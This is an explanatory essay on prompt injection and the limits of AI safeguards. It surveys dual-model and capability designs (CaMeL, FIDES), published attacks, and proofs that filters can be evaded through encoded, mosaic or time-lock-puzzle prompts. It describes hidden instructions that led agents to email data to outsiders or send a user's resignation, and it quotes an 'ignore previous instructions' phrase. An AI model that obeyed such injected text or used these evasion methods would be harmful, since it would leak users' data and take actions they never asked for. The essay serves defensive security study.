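An attack on Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, shows how the mechanism works when employees have been fooled. On 20 July 2022, at least 76 employees received text messages within a minute, with a link to a page that looked like the company's login page (Cloudflare, 2022). The attacker had registered the web address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to detect it. The page immediately sent whatever people typed to the attacker, then asked for a one-time code.

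Three Cloudflare employees entered their user names and passwords on a fake login page. The attacker tried these on the real page, and Cloudflare's logs show that the passwords were correct but the attempts failed at the security key. At around the same time, a very similar attack compromised Twilio, a communications company. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the two companies may have differed in other ways, and Cloudflare sells some of the products it credits. But the logs are strong evidence that the security keys kept the attacker out.

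Cloudflare's staff helped by starting to report the messages within about a minute, which let the security team block the phishing site on company devices, reset the three passwords and warn other targets. But the site stayed online for more than half an hour, and if the attacker had been able to use those passwords, a few minutes would have been enough.

### What a deceived person can still give away

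After collecting a code, the fake Cloudflare page also tried to download software that would let the attacker control the victim's computer remotely. None of the three employees got that far, and Cloudflare believes its other defences would have blocked the software, but a security key would not have.

Many accounts that accept a security key or passkey also accept something weaker. If a user can say "I've lost my key" and log in with a text message, an attacker can do the same. Google found that when it fell back on questions such as where the user had last signed in, protection against phishing could drop to 10%, because an attacker can ask the same questions on a fake page. Companies keep these alternatives because people do get locked out. When Google asked users to verify their identity in an experiment, 38% did not have access to their phone and 34% could not remember their secondary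 email address. Many organisations have yet to adopt even the older methods. In DSIT's survey, only 47% of British businesses used two-factor authentication of any kind.

An attacker can also wait until the user has logged in. The site then gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that identifies the user for the rest of the session, and malicious software on the computer can copy it. A site can limit the damage by asking for another touch of the key before an important action, such as a large transfer. But the key has no screen, so it can't show the user what they are approving. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that a clever attacker could change the amount of a transfer and let the user authorise it.

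Other attacks take place entirely on the real site. Many online services let users give an outside app access to their email or files. In consent phishing, the attacker registers an app with a plausible name and sends the victim a link to the service's own permission page, where the victim logs in with a passkey and clicks "accept". Device-code phishing abuses a login method meant for devices without a keyboard, such as televisions. The device displays a short code, and its owner approves the login by entering the code on the service's website. An attacker can start this login on their own computer and persuade someone else to enter the code. Origin binding doesn't help in either case, because the address is correct.

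A clerk who logs in with a security key can still be tricked into paying a fraudster's fake supplier invoice. According to Fortra's figures in APWG's report, fraudulent requests for wire transfers rose by 88% between the first and second quarters of 2026, and the average request was for $61,732. Much of the increase came from one gang, which sends fake invoices for executive coaching below a forged email exchange between the coaching firm and one of the target company's executives.

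Security keys removed one thing that a deceived person could give away, a secret that works for whoever holds it, but people are as easy to deceive as before. Removing it was possible because employees never needed to give that secret to another site. A clerk does need to pay invoices, so the employer can only restrict that ability. It might require a second person to approve any new bank details, but the fraudster may deceive that person too. A fixed limit on what one clerk can pay is more reliable because it holds however convincing the email is. However, it also blocks honest invoices above the limit and doesn't stop fraudulent ones below it.

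Some security researchers see prompt injection as social engineering aimed at a model. On that view, a designer could likewise accept that hidden text will sometimes deceive an assistant, and restrict what the assistant can then do. How much usefulness the assistant would lose depends on whether it needs the restricted powers for its work, as the clerk needs the authority to pay, or could do without them, as people could do without sharing their passwords.

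## The case for an architectural fix: dual-model and capability designs

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email and file storage. Some designers accept that hidden text will sometimes deceive the model, so they rely on ordinary software around it to prevent serious harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that a system may be able to resist prompt injection even if the model inside it can't. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* turns this into a rule that developers should check every action an agent proposes against a fixed external policy, whatever the agent's reason for proposing it.

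The approach is older than language models, and comes from an accident with a compiler.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

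The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. It was running with two sets of permissions, its own and the customer's, and had no way to specify to the operating system which set to use. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

The obvious patches didn't work well. The compiler couldn't refuse all writes to its own directory, because some customers might have a good reason to write there. Blocking writes only to the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two sets of permissions, but some programs soon needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for when a program could open a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

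Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and lets its holder use it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. Customers have no capability for the billing file, so they can't give the compiler one. The compiler doesn't need to check file names because it no longer uses them.

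Unix-like operating systems offer something similar. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides that shares Hardy's title, explains that the program that starts the compiler can open the debugging file itself and pass the compiler a file descriptor, a number that refers to the open file. The compiler can use the descriptors it receives, but can't access another file by guessing a number.

An AI assistant can become a confused deputy too, because it has the user's permission to send and delete emails and also reads emails from strangers. In some ways its position is worse than the compiler's, which at least stored the customer's file name separately from its own. A language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, so a designer who wants to treat the two differently has to separate them before they reach the model.

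### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed doing this with two models. The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller between them, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores the results.

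Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email.

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it in a variable called `$VAR1`, without showing the text to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt and sends it to the quarantined model.
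4. The controller stores the quarantined model's answer as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model that the summary is ready.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

If the email contains an order to delete the user's other messages, the quarantined model may attempt the deletion, but it can only produce text. The privileged model, which can delete messages, never receives the order. Willison lets the privileged model see an answer from the quarantined model only if the controller can check that the answer is on a fixed list, such as a set of email categories.

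The split seems to help even when the model is weak. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports a small experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model in which the split stopped leaks of secret data that a training-based defence failed to stop, although each result came from a single run.

Willison nevertheless called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that shows untrusted text to the privileged model could undo the protection. An attacker could also still trick the user, much as in phishing. Hidden text could make the quarantined model put scrambled private data in its summary, along with a request to paste it into a website to see a funny picture.

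### An injected address

Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), which introduced a system called CaMeL, described another problem. Willison acknowledged the flaw and explained the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. Under the dual-LLM pattern, the privileged model can plan this without reading the notes. It has the controller find the notes and the quarantined model extract the name and address, then fetches the document and sends it to that address.

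Suppose an attacker hides text in the notes. If the text is an instruction to forward all the user's email, the attack fails, because the quarantined model can't send anything and the privileged model never receives the text. But the text could instead give the attacker's address as Bob's. The quarantined model may then return that address, and the controller stores it in the variable for Bob's address. When the privileged model outputs a command to send the document to the address in that variable, the controller sends it to the attacker.

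Every step was part of the plan, and only the address was wrong, like the bank details when a clerk pays a fraudster's invoice.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) distinguish two security properties. An agent has control-flow integrity if untrusted text can't change which tools the plan calls, in what order or under what conditions. It has data-flow security if untrusted text can't manipulate the values passed to those calls or used to choose between branches of the plan. Separating the two models provides control-flow integrity but not data-flow security.

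### How CaMeL checks the address

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", keeps the two models and adds a way to control what happens to the data. Its privileged model writes the whole plan as a program before any tool opens the notes. The program is in a restricted form of Python, which language models already write well. For Bob's document, a simplified plan might look like this:

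```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
doc_name = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(doc_name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program and calls the tools. It also attaches labels, which CaMeL calls capabilities, to each value. The labels record where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). When the program uses one value to produce another, the interpreter carries the labels over to the new value.

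Suppose the document is confidential, and only the user and Bob may read it. After the attack, the interpreter holds these values:

| Value | Content | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The meeting notes, with the hidden text | From the notes file |
| `doc_name` | The name of the document Bob requested | Derived from the notes file |
| `address` | The attacker's address | Derived from the notes file |
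| `document` | The confidential document | From the user's drive, selected using the notes; only the user and Bob may read it |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the call, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call. A policy for `send_email` might allow a document to go only to people who may already read it. The attacker isn't one of them, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it. More persuasive hidden text wouldn't help the attacker, because the policy only compares the recipient's address with the list of permitted readers.

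The labels can't show whether an address is really Bob's. A genuine address in the notes would have the same source as the attacker's, so a policy that accepted only trusted sources would block both. A policy based on who may read the document lets Bob receive it, but only if the system already has his correct address. The attacker can still cause mistakes that the policy permits. For example, hidden text could change the document's name so that Bob receives a different document he has permission to read.

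Hardy's capabilities are tokens that give their holder access to a file, while CaMeL's are labels that describe a piece of data, and a separate policy determines what the agent may do with it. But they solve a similar problem. A Tymshare customer could overwrite the billing file just by naming it, which Hardy's capabilities would have prevented. With CaMeL, an attacker can't gain permission to receive the document just by writing an address in the meeting notes.

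Writing the plan as code also lets engineers analyse it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that helps a security team and must get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches a tool call, so it might do a lot of work before finding that the plan includes no approval. Their extension of CaMeL, CaMeLoT, first maps every route the program could take. A model checker, a tool that engineers use to verify hardware and software, then looks for a route that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and can rewrite the plan.

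Willison called CaMeL the first defence against prompt injection he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and liked that it didn't depend on adding more AI. CaMeL can also improve privacy, because the company hosting the privileged model receives the user's request but not the contents of their files, and a smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own computer.

### FIDES and information-flow control

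CaMeL's labels belong to information-flow control, an older area of computer security in which software tracks where data comes from and restricts where it can go. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk defined mathematically what it means for a program to be free from the confused-deputy attacks Hardy described. They related this definition to information-flow integrity, which concerns how untrusted data influences trusted results.

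Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied these methods to an agent called FIDES, developed at Microsoft. Each piece of data in their basic scheme has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the sets of people who may read each piece, the people who may read the result are those in both sets:

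*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂

For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one report, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

CaMeL's planner writes its whole program in advance, but FIDES's planner chooses one action at a time, so it can respond to trusted information it finds along the way. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the data's label with the label of the planner's conversation so far. It adds trusted data to a trusted conversation as normal text, but stores untrusted data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. With an email, the planner might see a trusted timestamp but only variable names in place of the subject and body.

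The planner can choose to open a variable, but the whole conversation then becomes untrusted. FIDES enforces policies before each tool call, including two fundamental ones. The first allows a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if both the decision to take it and its inputs are trusted. An agent that has opened an attacker's email therefore can't make the transfer, whether or not the email fooled it. The second allows information to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

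Developers can adjust these rules for each tool. For a messaging tool, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message. This would prevent the attack on Bob's document. It would also block the email if the notes were honest, because any address taken from the notes is untrusted. The user could get around this by typing Bob's address into the request.

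In some tasks, the planner's next step depends on what untrusted text contains. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. FIDES can have a quarantined model read the emails, with software that restricts its output to yes or no. The planner reads this answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model puts the meeting details into another variable, and the planner passes that variable to the calendar without reading it.

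An attacker can make the answer wrong, but can't use the answer to send the planner a new instruction. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so eight options give the attacker control of at most three bits. A developer still has to decide whether a wrong choice could do harm. If one option is to forward an email, controlling that choice might be enough to cause harm.

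### Six ways to restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a more general principle that covers designs like these. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
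| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads outside data | Alter the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about that document |
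| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted text through variables that it can't read | Alter the contents of the variables |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then processes outside data | Alter values in the program, unless a policy stops their use |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the chosen action, but not the later reply |

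CaMeL uses the code-then-execute pattern and adds labels and policies. FIDES is closest to the dual-LLM pattern, because its planner uses variables and chooses each action as it goes.

The best pattern depends on the job. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounts department. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model classifies each file as an invoice or not. Hidden text in a file can get that file included, but an attacker could do the same by sending a fake invoice. The text can't make the agent search for other files or send files to someone else.

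A fixed list of tools is sometimes much less secure than it seems. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file-organising assistant that has committed to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. If hidden text can influence how the assistant uses those commands, it might find sensitive files and move them to a public folder. The developer has to restrict what goes into each command as well as which commands the assistant can use.

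Email and calendar assistants suit these designs well. The choice and order of their actions should very rarely depend on a stranger's email, so a fixed plan need not make them much less useful. But if the assistant drafts a reply to an attacker, hidden text might still get it to include private information, perhaps in characters the user can't see. A policy on who may receive that information, like those in CaMeL and FIDES, can stop this.

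### How close this comes to a prepared statement

CaMeL follows the same order as a prepared statement. The planner writes the program first, with variables for anything it doesn't know yet, and the interpreter fills them in as the program runs. The meeting notes can't add a tool call to the plan, just as a customer's name can't add a command to a query. The interpreter enforces this separation without having to recognise an attack.

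This is the best argument that prompt injection has a structural fix. But a fixed plan doesn't check whether a document should go to the address in the notes. CaMeL needs its policies for that, just as the bank's website needs a separate permission check.

A quarantined model, unlike a database, interprets its input and may follow instructions in it. The separation stops those instructions from changing the plan, but it doesn't make the model's answer correct.

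An agent's planner can also undo the separation, much as a developer does by pasting a visitor's text into a query. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, tested CaMeL with its policies switched off on a task that involved reading a file and following its instructions. The planner wrote a program that could call any of several tools, depending on the file's contents. Although the program was fixed in advance, an attacker could still choose the agent's actions through the file, and an attack succeeded.

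The same thing can happen when agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system in which a coordinating agent used a database agent and a messaging agent. CaMeL protected each agent, but the researchers set no policies on data. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack, and hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

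The hidden instruction didn't change the plans of the coordinating agent or the database agent. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted, and its planner added a step that emailed the data to the outsider. The researchers fixed this by giving agents one channel for instructions and another for data, so the receiving planner never reads the untrusted data.

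### What the designs guarantee, and against whom

These designs protect against an outsider who can write text that the agent's tools will read, such as an email, a web page or an entry in a shared file. Costa and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change the user's request, the system prompt, the tool descriptions or the models. The developer also has to label data correctly and write suitable policies.

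Under those conditions, CaMeL ensures that the agent makes only tool calls that its plan contains and its policies allow. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs, but can't add one. FIDES prevents untrusted text from influencing the choice of any action that its policy reserves for trusted decisions, except through restricted answers that the policy accepts.

Control-flow integrity is enough to stop many attacks. In one set of simulated banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that 97 of 144 combinations of task and attack needed a tool call or file access that the user's task would never involve. In the other 47, the attacker could succeed using steps that might reasonably be in the plan, so safety depended on controlling the data.

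FIDES's guarantee for secret data is called explicit secrecy. Suppose the steps the agent took in a particular run were applied to two versions of the stored data that differ only in parts the attacker can't see. Explicit secrecy requires that the results also look the same to the attacker, so the agent can't copy a secret into a message the attacker can read. But the definition holds the steps fixed, so it doesn't cover what an attacker might learn from the agent's choice of steps.

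CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found errors in how it tracks labels. They designed a small programming language for agents and proved that it has a stronger property called noninterference. If two runs have inputs that differ only in secret data, each possible public result must have the same probability in both, apart from differences caused by runs that never finish. The proof, which a computer has checked, covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is working.

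Their result precisely supports the idea that a system can be secure when its model is not. As long as a plan doesn't explicitly mark untrusted data as trusted, even a model entirely under an attacker's control can't write a plan that breaks the tools' policies. If the plan does, the attacker may be able to influence actions that need trusted data, but still can't use the relabeling to reveal secrets that the labels protect.

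These guarantees don't ensure that the agent's answers are true. Costa and colleagues note that one malicious email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary of all the emails it was reading. The agent would then send the empty summary to the right person, as planned. A developer could require the text of every message to come from trusted sources, but then the agent couldn't summarise ordinary email.

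The guarantees also depend on an honest user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an email assistant has the same access as its user, who gains nothing by attacking it, so the assumption is reasonable there. It fails for jailbreaks because the harmful request comes from the user, and the system treats that request as trusted from the start.

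## The case that models will always be open to deception

Designs like CaMeL limit the harm a deceived model can do, but they don't make the model itself harder to deceive. Some security specialists think models will always be open to deception, and several groups of researchers have tried to prove it.

### Only the next token

In the NCSC post, David C argues that people who treat prompt injection as another SQL injection will choose the wrong defences. Parameterised queries work because they enforce the database engine's existing distinction between commands and data.

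A language model has no distinction between instructions and data to enforce. It predicts the next token from all the text it receives, and the developer's instructions and a stranger's email influence that prediction through the same calculation. Developers can train the model to favour their instructions, mark which text is data, or scan for attacks. These methods can make failures rarer, but in David C's view they apply the ideas of "instruction" and "data" to a technology that has neither.

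David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Capabilities would have fixed Tymshare's compiler, but nothing comparable stops a model from following a stranger's instruction as if it came from its user. An organisation can only reduce the likelihood and impact of such attacks. David C presents this as probable, writing that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated".

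The argument's weakest step is inferring the missing boundary from next-token prediction. A model may compute a great deal before it predicts each token, and in principle it could learn to track where each passage came from and predict accordingly. The argument does establish that only training makes a model do this, and training seems to have taught current models something else.

Ye and colleagues put identical snippets of neutral text inside each kind of role tag, then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify the surrounding tag. They tested it on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The probe correctly picked out the model's private reasoning. It gave almost the same result after the researchers deleted every tag, and again after they put the whole conversation inside tags meant for the user's words.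 The model was identifying its own reasoning more by its writing style than by the tag.

People rarely confuse their own thoughts with someone else's speech, because the speech arrives through their ears. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ye and colleagues expect defenders to keep countering attacks one at a time unless models achieve "genuine role perception". Ye also told MIT Technology Review that there was "a real probability" that the problem was fundamentally unsolvable, according to the extract in Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*. The experiment can't settle that prediction, which is about training.

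The NCSC's pessimism about the model is compatible with optimism about the system around it. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can reach, and to lower the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant that opens a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do. FIDES enforces a similar rule, and David C cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on preventing injection through design.

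### When the mixing is the point

*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares language models with the old telephone network. AT&T could change its signalling tones or try to keep them secret, but callers could always find new tricks. Engineers can likewise block each prompt injection once they know about it, but they have no way to block the whole class.

One large difference, according to Schneier, is that people want a language model to change its behaviour in response to what it reads. He describes this as the model modifying itself, which is true only of training, since a prompt changes the model's output but not its weights. His point still holds, because a model that text could not influence would be secure but useless. Even so, he expected that some researcher would "someday" work out how to separate data from control.

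In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (January 2026), Schneier and Raghavan asked why the same trick fails on people. Suppose a customer at a drive-through restaurant orders a burger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash in the drawer. The worker refuses because they know what the job involves and what customers may ask for. If a request feels wrong, they can stop and fetch a manager. A chatbot will also answer correctly if someone describes this scene and asks what the worker should do. But it may fail to distinguish actually taking orders from discussing a hypothetical restaurant.

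Schneier and Raghavan blame some of this vulnerability on choices that developers could change. Developers train models to answer instead of admitting doubt, to please the user, and to handle average cases instead of rare hostile ones. They call prompt injection "unsolvable" but also write, "We honestly don't know" whether a model that takes commands and untrusted text through one channel could be immune. The second position is easier to defend than the first. For now, they think an agent can have only two of three qualities: fast, smart and secure. They suggest that a restaurant pick fast and secure, with a narrow model that takes food orders and sends everything else to a manager.

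### An email that worked half the time

OpenAI makes the comparison with fraud most directly. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company described an attack on its browser agent. An attacker emails hidden instructions to a user. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, follows the instructions and sends the user's resignation to their chief executive. OpenAI fixed this case but wrote that prompt injection, like scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic also thinks full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

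OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why the company thinks of the problem as social engineering. At first, attackers could get some models to follow a direct order placed in a Wikipedia article. As models learned to resist this, attackers began writing more plausible stories. Outside researchers reported one such email in 2025. It looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, but among some ordinary tasks it said the reader's AI assistant was fully authorised to collect an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for detailed research on that day's emails about a new employee process.

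The 50% figure is for one email paired with a request that suited it, so it isn't a general failure rate. The example is still useful because the email contains little that a filter could recognise as hostile. Whether it is an attack depends on whether the restructuring was real and anyone had given the authorisation. OpenAI compares detecting such a message to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

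OpenAI concludes that it should treat an agent like a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and some lies will succeed, so the employer's software limits how much the worker can refund. To find where an agent needs limits, OpenAI uses source-sink analysis. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as a web page it reads. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, so a defender can leave the source open and guard the sink. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats injection as the first step of a longer attack, which gives defenders later chances to stop it.

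### Checking the address instead of the story

OpenAI's Safe Url guards one such sink, the ability to open web addresses. An address can carry private information to an attacker, as in the flaw that Microsoft fixed. In a harmless example from OpenAI's help page, a link to a car search reveals that the user lives in London. The city makes the link useful, so a rule against all personal information in links would block helpful ones.

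OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a test for deciding which links an agent can open automatically. A separate program explores the public web, as a search engine does, with no access to anyone's conversations. The agent can open an address automatically only if that program has already seen exactly the same address. An address newly built from a user's private data will almost certainly fail, and the agent then has to find another source or ask the user. A list of trusted websites wouldn't be enough, because many reputable sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere. It would also produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

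The test ignores the contents of the attacker's page, so it works however persuasive the page is. OpenAI claims only that the test prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. The page may still contain false information, or instructions that the agent follows in some other way. An agent's choice between several public addresses can also reveal a little information. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests ways to reduce that leak, and warns that some developers at OpenAI might not know they should use the test.

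### A prompt for every behaviour

Restricting an agent's actions does little to stop a user who wants a forbidden answer, because the answer itself is harmful. Most attempts at formal proof apply to this case.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (*P*₋) and one well behaved (*P*₊):

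*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

The weight α is the bad source's share before anyone types a prompt, and safety training can make it tiny. But the prompt is evidence about which source is producing the text. Each sentence an attacker writes that is typical of the bad source makes that source a more likely explanation of the conversation, and the model's output shifts towards it. On average, each such sentence multiplies the odds of the bad source by at least *e*^β, where β measures how different the two sources are. After *n* sentences, the odds have grown from roughly α to roughly α*e*^(β*n*), which becomes large as *n* grows, for any α above zero.

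Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of this length is enough:

*n* = (1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

They score behaviour from −1 to 1, and ε is how close the model's average score must come to the level they assume for the bad source. For Meta's Llama models, they estimate that β is between 5 and 20. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, an attacker needs about five sentences if α is one in a billion. Making the behaviour a billion times rarer, so that α is one in a billion billion, raises that only to about nine.

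A longer system prompt forces the attacker to write a proportionally longer prompt, and so do the model's own refusals during a conversation. Generating 100 replies and choosing the best-behaved adds only ln(100)/β, or about one sentence, to the prompt the attacker needs. The researchers also found that β was about five times larger in a safety-trained Llama model than in the same model before that training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

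The proof assumes that a model divides into two such sources and that the bad one stays bad whatever the prompt. If training removed a behaviour entirely, α would be zero and the theorem wouldn't apply. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that adjust the model's internal activity while it runs, or separate classifiers, which might notice a prompt full of bad behaviour. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the two sources from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. Prompting the original with text from the copy made it behave badly within a few sentences, but the traits they tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. The numbers may be quite different for weapons instructions.

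### Codes and mosaics

A provider could instead filter the model's answers. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no such filter can block every forbidden answer and still be useful. Suppose the filter allows a certain cake recipe. Some reversible code turns a forbidden answer into exactly that recipe. If the model can apply any code a user describes, the recipe might be the forbidden answer in disguise, and a filter that has to block every disguised version must block it. The same reasoning applies to every other allowed answer, so the filter has to allow everything or nothing.

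This proves less than it seems to, because the user would need a code that turns that particular answer into that particular recipe before seeing the answer. A practical attacker would use ordinary encryption, which produces gibberish that a provider could refuse to send. The provider may also see the user explaining the code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover filters on what users type.

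One argument that models will always be open to deception uses Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. It shows that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. Since users can give a model programs to run, no filter can correctly judge every input. However, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. For real computers, the long struggle to detect malicious software is better evidence that filtering is hard.

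Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a user can evade a filter without using a code, by asking for harmless components in separate conversations and putting them together afterwards. They call this a mosaic prompt. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, but many legitimate programs also encrypt files. A filter that judges each conversation separately would miss the ransomware because no single conversation contains all of it. The user must know how the components fit together, though a model might help with that too.

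In the extreme case, a model that can only answer yes or no could reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time. At 8 bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 conversations, which gives a provider many chances to notice. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. Mosaic prompts are more a reason to follow that advice than to give up, because a provider who can connect the conversations has information that the filter lacks.

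### A request the filter has no time to read

Providers want a filter that uses much less compute than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no such prompt filter can work. The proof assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers.

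In one kind of puzzle, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. With *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77, the solver does ten squarings in order and gets 16. The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut because they know that 77 is 7 × 11. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the maker can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. Anyone can factor 77, but if the two primes are large enough, nobody knows a practical way to find the shortcut from *n* alone. The maker can then choose *t* to make the puzzle as slow to solve as they like.

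In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that solving a puzzle unlocks it, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the apparently random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, recover the request and obey it. A filter that runs much faster can't solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

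Ball and colleagues construct a model that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles, which no ordinary chatbot does. They concede that the model may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a platform for automated financial contracts, in which a flaw that had seemed theoretical cost more than $60 million. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that a capable model can follow a code or a hint that a much smaller filter misses. A provider could use a filter as capable as the model, but would then have to make the filter itself trustworthy.

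They also construct a case in which a filter on answers fails even when it has more computing time than the model. The case depends on a standard of harm that the filter has no practical way to check. They acknowledge that filters on answers are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Such filters are therefore much better suited to blocking instructions for a known poison than to judging whether a complicated business plan will hurt someone.

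Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, so safety has to come from inside the model. Wolf and colleagues found that safety inside the model also has a limit. Providers combine refusal training with filters, and neither proof covers that combination. Wolf's proof leaves out filters, and Ball's assumes that the model obeys the hidden request.

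### Two proofs from 2026

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model receives them. It proves that the wrapper can't leave every safe prompt unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly and also make every result safe.

Suppose each prompt has a danger score from 0 to 1, and only scores below 0.5 count as safe. The wrapper leaves prompts scoring 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If similar prompts get similar rewrites, the prompt at the score these approach, exactly 0.5, must also stay unchanged. That prompt doesn't count as safe, so the wrapper has failed.

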